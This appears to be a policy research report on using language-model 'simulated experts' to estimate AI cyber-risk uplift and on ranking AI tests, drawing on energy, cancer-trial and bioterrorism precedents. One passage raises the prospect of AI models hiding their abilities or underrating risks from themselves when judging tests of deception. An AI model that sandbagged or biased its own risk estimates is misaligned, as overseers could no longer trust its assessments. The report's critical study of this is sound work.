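As a rough guide, multiplying the medians gives 12,000 attempts a year from the human figures, about 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 157,500 from Opus 4.1's. Both models listed similar limits on crime, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates of how much growth those limits would allow differed. Their written reasons do not explain why Opus 4.1's total was about 19 times GPT-5.1's.

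The most instructive failure concerned ransom payments. The briefing sheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. The organisers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

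Discussion then made the Opus panel worse. The one simulated expert that had used the intended meaning cut its estimate from $575,000, far above the others, to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". A human might also defer to the group, but the simulated experts seem especially prone to it. Human experts mentioned the panel's average or feedback in 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with 46% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Opus 4.1.

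When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate at the lowest level of AI ability was within 6% of $550,000.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists for SaferAI's nine cyber risk models. It first analysed what a benchmark task required, then estimated how an AI able to solve that task would affect the attack. They told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. A second round made little difference in early trials, so they used only one.

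For the ransomware risk model, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk from AI were in some cases more than ten times as high as the language model's.

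The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the instructions said the AI could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' total estimates rose steadily with difficulty, but these experts had seen all the tasks at once, which makes it easier to keep estimates in a consistent order.

Results looked more favourable in one test, where Murray and colleagues had the simulated experts estimate uplift separately from Cybench and BountyBench scores for AI models with known scores on both. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the method was internally consistent.

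Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose AI would raise an attack's success rate from 25% to 60%, but the simulated experts' estimates are 32% using one benchmark and 35% using the other. These estimates pass the consistency test but miss most of the effect. Both come from the same language model, with the same assumptions about criminals and the same starting figure, so they would probably share any mistake. The test is also easy to pass when uplift is small. If every estimate lies between 25% and 28%, no two can differ by more than three points, whatever the benchmarks show.

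### Objections to simulated experts

Five simulated experts should not be counted as five separate opinions, because giving them different job descriptions seems to add little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists with five copies of one skilled forecaster, the panel's average estimates in the Cybench comparison moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi structure, rather than the specialists' supposed knowledge, produces good estimates. But the experiment kept that structure, so it can't show what the structure contributes.

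Averaging helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If any two of n experts have errors with a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth 1.25. Using models from several developers should help more than inventing more job descriptions. Even then, the developers train their models on many of the same websites and papers. Agreement with human experts may partly reflect the fact that the models have read what those experts wrote.

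The process can also become circular. SaferAI used a language model to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. Other simulated experts then estimated the danger from an AI able to solve each task. If language models misunderstand what makes hacking difficult, both stages could contain the same error. A human specialist checked part of the ranking, and another reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. But a reviewer who sees thousands of plausible-looking numbers may not examine any of them closely.

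A more uncomfortable problem is that AI systems would be judging the dangers of AI systems, sometimes including themselves. Their developers have a commercial interest in low estimates, although none of these studies shows that training has biased the answers. Researchers could easily check whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models overrate or underrate agents built on their own company's models, because the benchmark tables include agents from both. The concern is greatest for tests of deception. If a funder wants to know whether a model hides its abilities, it makes little sense to let that model, or a closely related one, decide how much the test is worth.

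### Using language models before the experts answer

Despite these objections, a model can help prepare a human panel. In their unpublished working on the ransom question, all five of GPT-5.1's simulated experts pointed out that the briefing sheet was inconsistent. If an organiser had run the questions through the model first, they could have corrected the wording before nine people saw it. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost Lorenz and Fritz $10.94 and took under 11 minutes.

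Organisers should read the model's working, where the developer makes it available, as well as its final reasons. Only the working showed that Opus 4.1's experts had used the $165,000 figure, which they did not mention in the explanations they submitted.

Organisers can also use a model to test how the estimates depend on the evidence file. They can remove one document at a time to see which removals change the estimates, which would exhaust a human panel, or add new evidence. In a repeat of an expert study on sea-level rise, Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the original study had ended, and its median estimates fell by about 20%. They don't claim that the new figures are better, but a fall of that size in a risk model would be an easy-to-obtain sign that the human experts should look again.

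Using the model to decide which questions humans never see is riskier. Lorenz and Fritz suggest reserving human experts for the core quantities and using language models for less critical ones, but it is hard to know which are which. SaferAI's simulated experts did worst on quantities, the factors on which the humans also disagreed most, so a screen based on the simulated answers could drop the questions that need a human panel. A funder could guard against this by sending humans a random sample of the questions left to the model, though the protection is limited. If ten of 50 such answers were badly wrong, a sample of ten would miss all of them about 8% of the time.

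The organisers should keep the model's estimates from the panel until everyone has answered privately. Otherwise its number may act as an anchor.

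## What happened when other fields ranked research this way?

No published study seems to have used the whole method to rank AI tests, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. Researchers have used expert forecasts to work out how governments should divide money between energy technologies. An American cancer network has tried value-of-information analysis on proposed trials, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ranked biological weapons using probabilities estimated by experts.

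| | Energy research | Cancer trials | Bioterrorism | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Decades of prices for established technologies | Earlier trials and cancer registries | Very few attacks | Many test scores, few records of harm |
| Measure of success | Cost of energy or of meeting a climate target | Length and quality of life, and cost | Mainly deaths | None that covers every harm |
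| Opponents who adapt | No | No | Yes | Yes: attackers, and perhaps the model itself |
| Useful life of a finding | Often decades | Ten years, by the analysts' assumption | DHS repeats the assessment every two years | Often months |

### Energy: forecasts under different budgets

In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Anadón, Baker and Bosetti review 31 studies that asked European and American specialists about the future cost and performance of energy technologies, usually in 2030 or 2050. Most of the studies asked for forecasts at several levels of public research spending. A funder of AI tests needs the same kind of forecast to judge how much difference its money would make.

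Analysts then put the forecasts into computer models of the energy system and searched for the best way to spend a research budget. In one analysis, a government could spend $1.7bn, $4bn or $33bn on solar research, with similar options for nuclear power, biofuels and other technologies. The model estimated how each outcome would affect the cost of limiting climate change.

The best portfolio changed when analysts kept the same model but used expert forecasts from a different research group, and also when they kept the forecasts but switched models. A larger budget shifted money from carbon capture to nuclear power in two studies and the other way in four. Solar's share sometimes rose and fell as the budget grew, probably because solar research is useful even on a small scale and can fill whatever gap the larger programmes leave in the budget.

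One fairly common finding was that stricter climate targets favoured technologies that make the energy system more flexible, such as storage and electric vehicles. A funder of AI tests may likewise find that several models identify the same broad group of tests but rank those tests differently.

The review doesn't show that governments changed their budgets because of these analyses. One study found that American public spending on energy research could rise at least tenfold and still pay for itself, but Anadón and colleagues say that persuading policymakers to use such results is a major challenge. They also describe current spending decisions as opaque, which would make any influence hard to trace.

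### Were the energy experts right?

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier expert forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from two simple formulas, with actual costs in 2019. Moore's law assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law assumes a steady percentage fall each time total production doubles; if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it by 49%.

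The formulas did better overall. Their ranges contained the actual 2019 costs more often, and their middle forecasts were closer to the truth. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology, which Meng and colleagues attribute partly to widespread policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the formulas', so the experts were more confident despite their worse record.

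The researchers warn in a CMCC press release, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the comparison covers a single period and a group of related technologies. The six results are therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones. But they fit a wider pattern. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past technology forecasts often find experts inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

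Social pressure may be one reason experts underestimate how far costs will fall. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Collecting estimates privately should help, though an expert may still hesitate to write down a number that sounds absurd to her.

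Forecasters have also underestimated technical progress in AI. Organisers should therefore compare a panel's forecasts of benchmark scores with a simple trend fitted to past scores before relying on the panel. They can't do this for the number of people AI might help to commit mass murder, because there is no past data to fit.

A shared error doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If experts underestimated every programme's benefit by half, the order would stay the same. But for 2030, the formulas gave lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which manufacturers build from many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. Replacing the experts with formulas could therefore change which technologies look promising, as well as how promising they look overall.

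Forecasts that depend on funding are especially hard to check. Suppose experts say a technology will cost $50 with a large research budget and $80 with a small one. If the government chooses the small budget and the technology ends up costing $60, the experts were too pessimistic about that case, but nobody learns what it would have cost with the large budget. The same problem affects estimates of what a cancelled red-teaming programme would have found.

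### Cancer trials: a panel sees the analysis

SWOG, a large network that runs cancer trials in the United States, tested value-of-information analysis more directly. Its executive committee scores proposals and decides which to send to the National Cancer Institute for possible funding. Carlson, Kim and colleagues analysed nine proposals between February 2015 and December 2016 (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018). Committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the analysis.

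The analysts kept their models small, with a patient either alive before the trial's main outcome, alive after it, or dead. They simulated the results each trial might produce and estimated how those results would change treatment, and therefore patients' health and costs. They finished each analysis in the short time between a proposal's statistical review and the committee's meeting. This speed is encouraging for AI testing, where a slow analysis may be useless.

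Clinicians found it hard to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, so the analysts used a survey that included historical success rates. They sent it to everyone on the relevant disease committee so that the estimate wouldn't depend on the people proposing the trial. When they didn't use the survey, they relied on how often SWOG's past trials had met their goals. Funders of AI tests could copy the survey immediately, but most would need to start keeping records before they could use a historical success rate.

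The places in this table follow from the published scores, with ties marked by an equals sign:

| Proposed trial (patients) | Estimated value | Score before | Score after | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin (600) | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9 | 8= |
| Bladder (616) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 | 5= | 1= |
| Breast (276) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 | 5= | 5 |
| Pancreatic (132) | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2= | 4 |
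| Breast (60) | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 | 7 | 6 |
| Breast (1,000) | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2= | 3 |
| Gastric (219) | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 | 2= | 7 |
| Colorectal (86) | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 | 1 | 1= |
| Colorectal (102) | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8 | 8= |

The order changed, with the bladder trial rising from joint fifth to joint first and the gastric trial falling from joint second to seventh. But the trial with by far the highest estimated value kept the worst score, and the committee did not switch any recommendation between "approve" and "reject". By the method's own standard, analysis is valuable only if it changes a decision, so this analysis had no value, at least for these nine proposals.

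Carlson and colleagues report a significant difference between the rankings before and after (P = 0.03). However, the P value mainly shows that the committee became harsher, because the test checks whether scores moved mostly in one direction, and seven of the eight scores that changed got worse. If every score had worsened by half a point, the order would have stayed the same, but the test would have given an even stronger result.

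The pilot provides weak evidence that the estimates affected the scores. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 points for the five proposals with negative values and by 0.05 for the four with positive values. If the estimates had no effect, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 11% under a standard rank test, which agrees with Carlson and colleagues' finding of no significant association. The pilot had no comparison group that scored proposals twice without seeing the analysis, so some of the change may have come from reconsidering the proposals.

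The negative values came mainly from expensive drugs. The analysts valued a year of healthy life at $150,000, and some treatments would have cost more than the health they produced was worth at that rate. Information can't have a negative value for someone who uses it well, so the analysts presumably assumed that a successful trial would lead doctors to prescribe such drugs anyway.

Researchers complained that this penalised them for prices they didn't control. The analysts therefore added a second figure that excluded treatment costs, which was positive for all nine proposals. They also gave values per patient, because the totals put rare cancers at a disadvantage. So even people in a field with an established measure of health can disagree about what to count. AI testing has no such measure, and its funders would probably disagree much more.

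At the end, 42% of the 12 committee members who answered a survey supported adding the analysis to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. The reception was similar in an earlier British pilot, where, according to Carlson and colleagues, committees found the results interesting and potentially useful but did not change their decisions.

The analysts assumed that a trial's findings would stay relevant for ten years. At their discount rate of 3% a year, a finding worth $1m annually is worth about $8.5m over ten years. If an AI developer replaces the tested model after one year, a finding with the same annual value is worth only about $1m in total. An analysis that costs $50,000 is therefore easier to justify for a cancer trial than for a test of one AI model, unless the test's findings also apply to the model's successors.

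### Bioterrorism: probabilities for people who adapt

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats regularly, partly to guide spending on defences. The first assessment came out in 2006 and ranked 28 agents, such as anthrax. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

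The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree, a method that came from nuclear safety. The tree had 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent, production and possible intervention by the authorities. Experts gave probabilities for the branches at each stage, and a computer combined them with estimates of deaths. The final chart showed each agent's expected deaths as a share of the total for all agents, with a range.

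DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method, and in 2008 the council advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures, with probabilities set in advance, even though terrorists can watch a country's defences and change their plans. The council wanted the analysis to derive the probability of each choice from the attackers' aims and the defences they face.

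An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. Experts think terrorists would use agent A in 80% of attacks and agent B in 20%. An attack with A would kill 1,000 people and one with B would kill 600. The government can buy a vaccine that reduces the deaths in an attack with A to 100, or improve hospitals, which would cut deaths from both agents by 40%.

| | Average deaths per attack if choices stay fixed | Average deaths per attack if attackers respond |
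|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 920 | 920 |
| Vaccine against A | 200 | 600, because they all switch to B |
| Better hospitals | 552 | 552, because A is still deadlier and choices don't change |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks much better. If attackers learn about it and switch, better hospitals save more lives.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) called most of its conclusions sound and practical, and said it had already acted on several. But it argued that the main objections did not justify abandoning the assessment. It said intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed attackers always know which choice will kill the most people, which even the US government can't always predict. Risk specialists polled at DHS's request disagreed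 about whether the original approach was acceptable.

DHS was right that a perfectly informed attacker is also an unrealistic assumption. In the example, the vaccine remains the better purchase unless more than about 90% of attackers switch to B. But DHS's reply doesn't address how buying a new defence could change terrorists' plans and make a previously correct probability wrong. Analysts can ask experts what attackers would do under each defence, which takes more questions but doesn't require a full model of terrorists' thinking.

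The same applies to AI misuse. If a test leads one company to block help with phishing, some criminals will use another company's model or another kind of fraud. Analysts estimating the test's value should ask how many criminals would switch, instead of assuming that every blocked request prevents a crime.

The committee also objected to dividing by total risk. A chart might show that anthrax accounts for 30% of the danger without showing whether the total is ten expected deaths or 10,000, and a government needs to know that before it spends money. DHS replied that the officials using the assessment wanted relative figures, and that it could easily remove the scaling. Relative figures aren't enough for a funder of tests, who has to compare a test's value with its price.

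Another recommendation seems to conflict with the usual advice to ask experts for ranges. DHS had asked for a probability distribution over each probability, and the committee said that using only the averages would have given the same answer with much less work. That may be true for ranking threats by expected deaths, but to rank research, an analyst has to know how far new evidence could move an estimate.

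DHS also said in its defence that a simpler scoring exercise had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both methods may rest on the same mistaken assumptions. DHS had also planned work on decision models for the 2009 financial year, and in October 2008 it promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, wrote that nothing in the 2008 edition would change their verdict on the method.

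### Did the assessments change spending?

*Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how DHS used this work and similar assessments. DHS had spent at least $70m on more than 20 of them since 2004. It drew on them directly for two of its 12 plans for responding to such attacks. Officials said they had drawn on them indirectly for another seven plans, but could not document how. They had not used the assessments for the other three, and said that for two of those they hadn't known the assessments existed.

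The assessments directly informed only one of the seven detection and response programmes in the audit. DHS used them to confirm that its BioWatch system could generally detect the most dangerous agents. This was a sensible check, but it isn't evidence that the ranking shifted money between programmes.

The auditors recommended written rules on when staff should use the assessments. DHS agreed, then put the work on hold, and in 2016 GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then, twelve years after the directive, DHS was developing something closer to a ranking of programmes. It had identified 102 that could affect the risk of such attacks and was starting to estimate how much each could reduce it. A funder of AI tests should start with the list of programmes and decisions, and build only as much of the risk model as that list requires.

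### Evidence that ranking improves results

A ranking can change without improving. In the cancer pilot, random numbers labelled as estimates of value might also have changed some of the committee's scores. To show an improvement, researchers would have to find that projects chosen with the analysis led to better treatment, cheaper energy or fewer deaths than projects chosen without it, and none of the three cases provides that comparison.

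Evidence that one way of choosing research projects works better than another would be hard to obtain. *Bringing rigour to energy innovation policy evaluation* (Pless, Hepburn and Farrell, 2020) discusses five challenges in measuring whether public support for energy innovation works at all, which is a simpler question. In health, few organisations use a purely quantitative method that others could study. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of published practice, found that more than two-thirds of approaches relied on interpretive methods such as structured discussion, and about a fifth combined these with quantitative ones.

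Funders could compare formal ranking with ordinary peer review by randomly assigning each funding round to one of them, then counting how many of the chosen AI tests changed a developer's decision. If the true rates were 40% with formal ranking and 20% with peer review, the trial would need about 80 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. Few funders pay for 160 tests, so several would have to take part and agree in advance on what counts as a changed decision.

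A single funder can still collect useful evidence. Before paying for each test, it could record the probability that the result will change a named decision, then check a year later whether it did. If the funder gave 50% to each of 20 tests and only three changed a decision, its estimates were almost certainly too high, since a fair coin gives three or fewer heads in 20 tosses only about 0.1% of the time. This check would show whether one of the ranking's most important inputs was badly wrong, though not whether the ranking had chosen the best tests.
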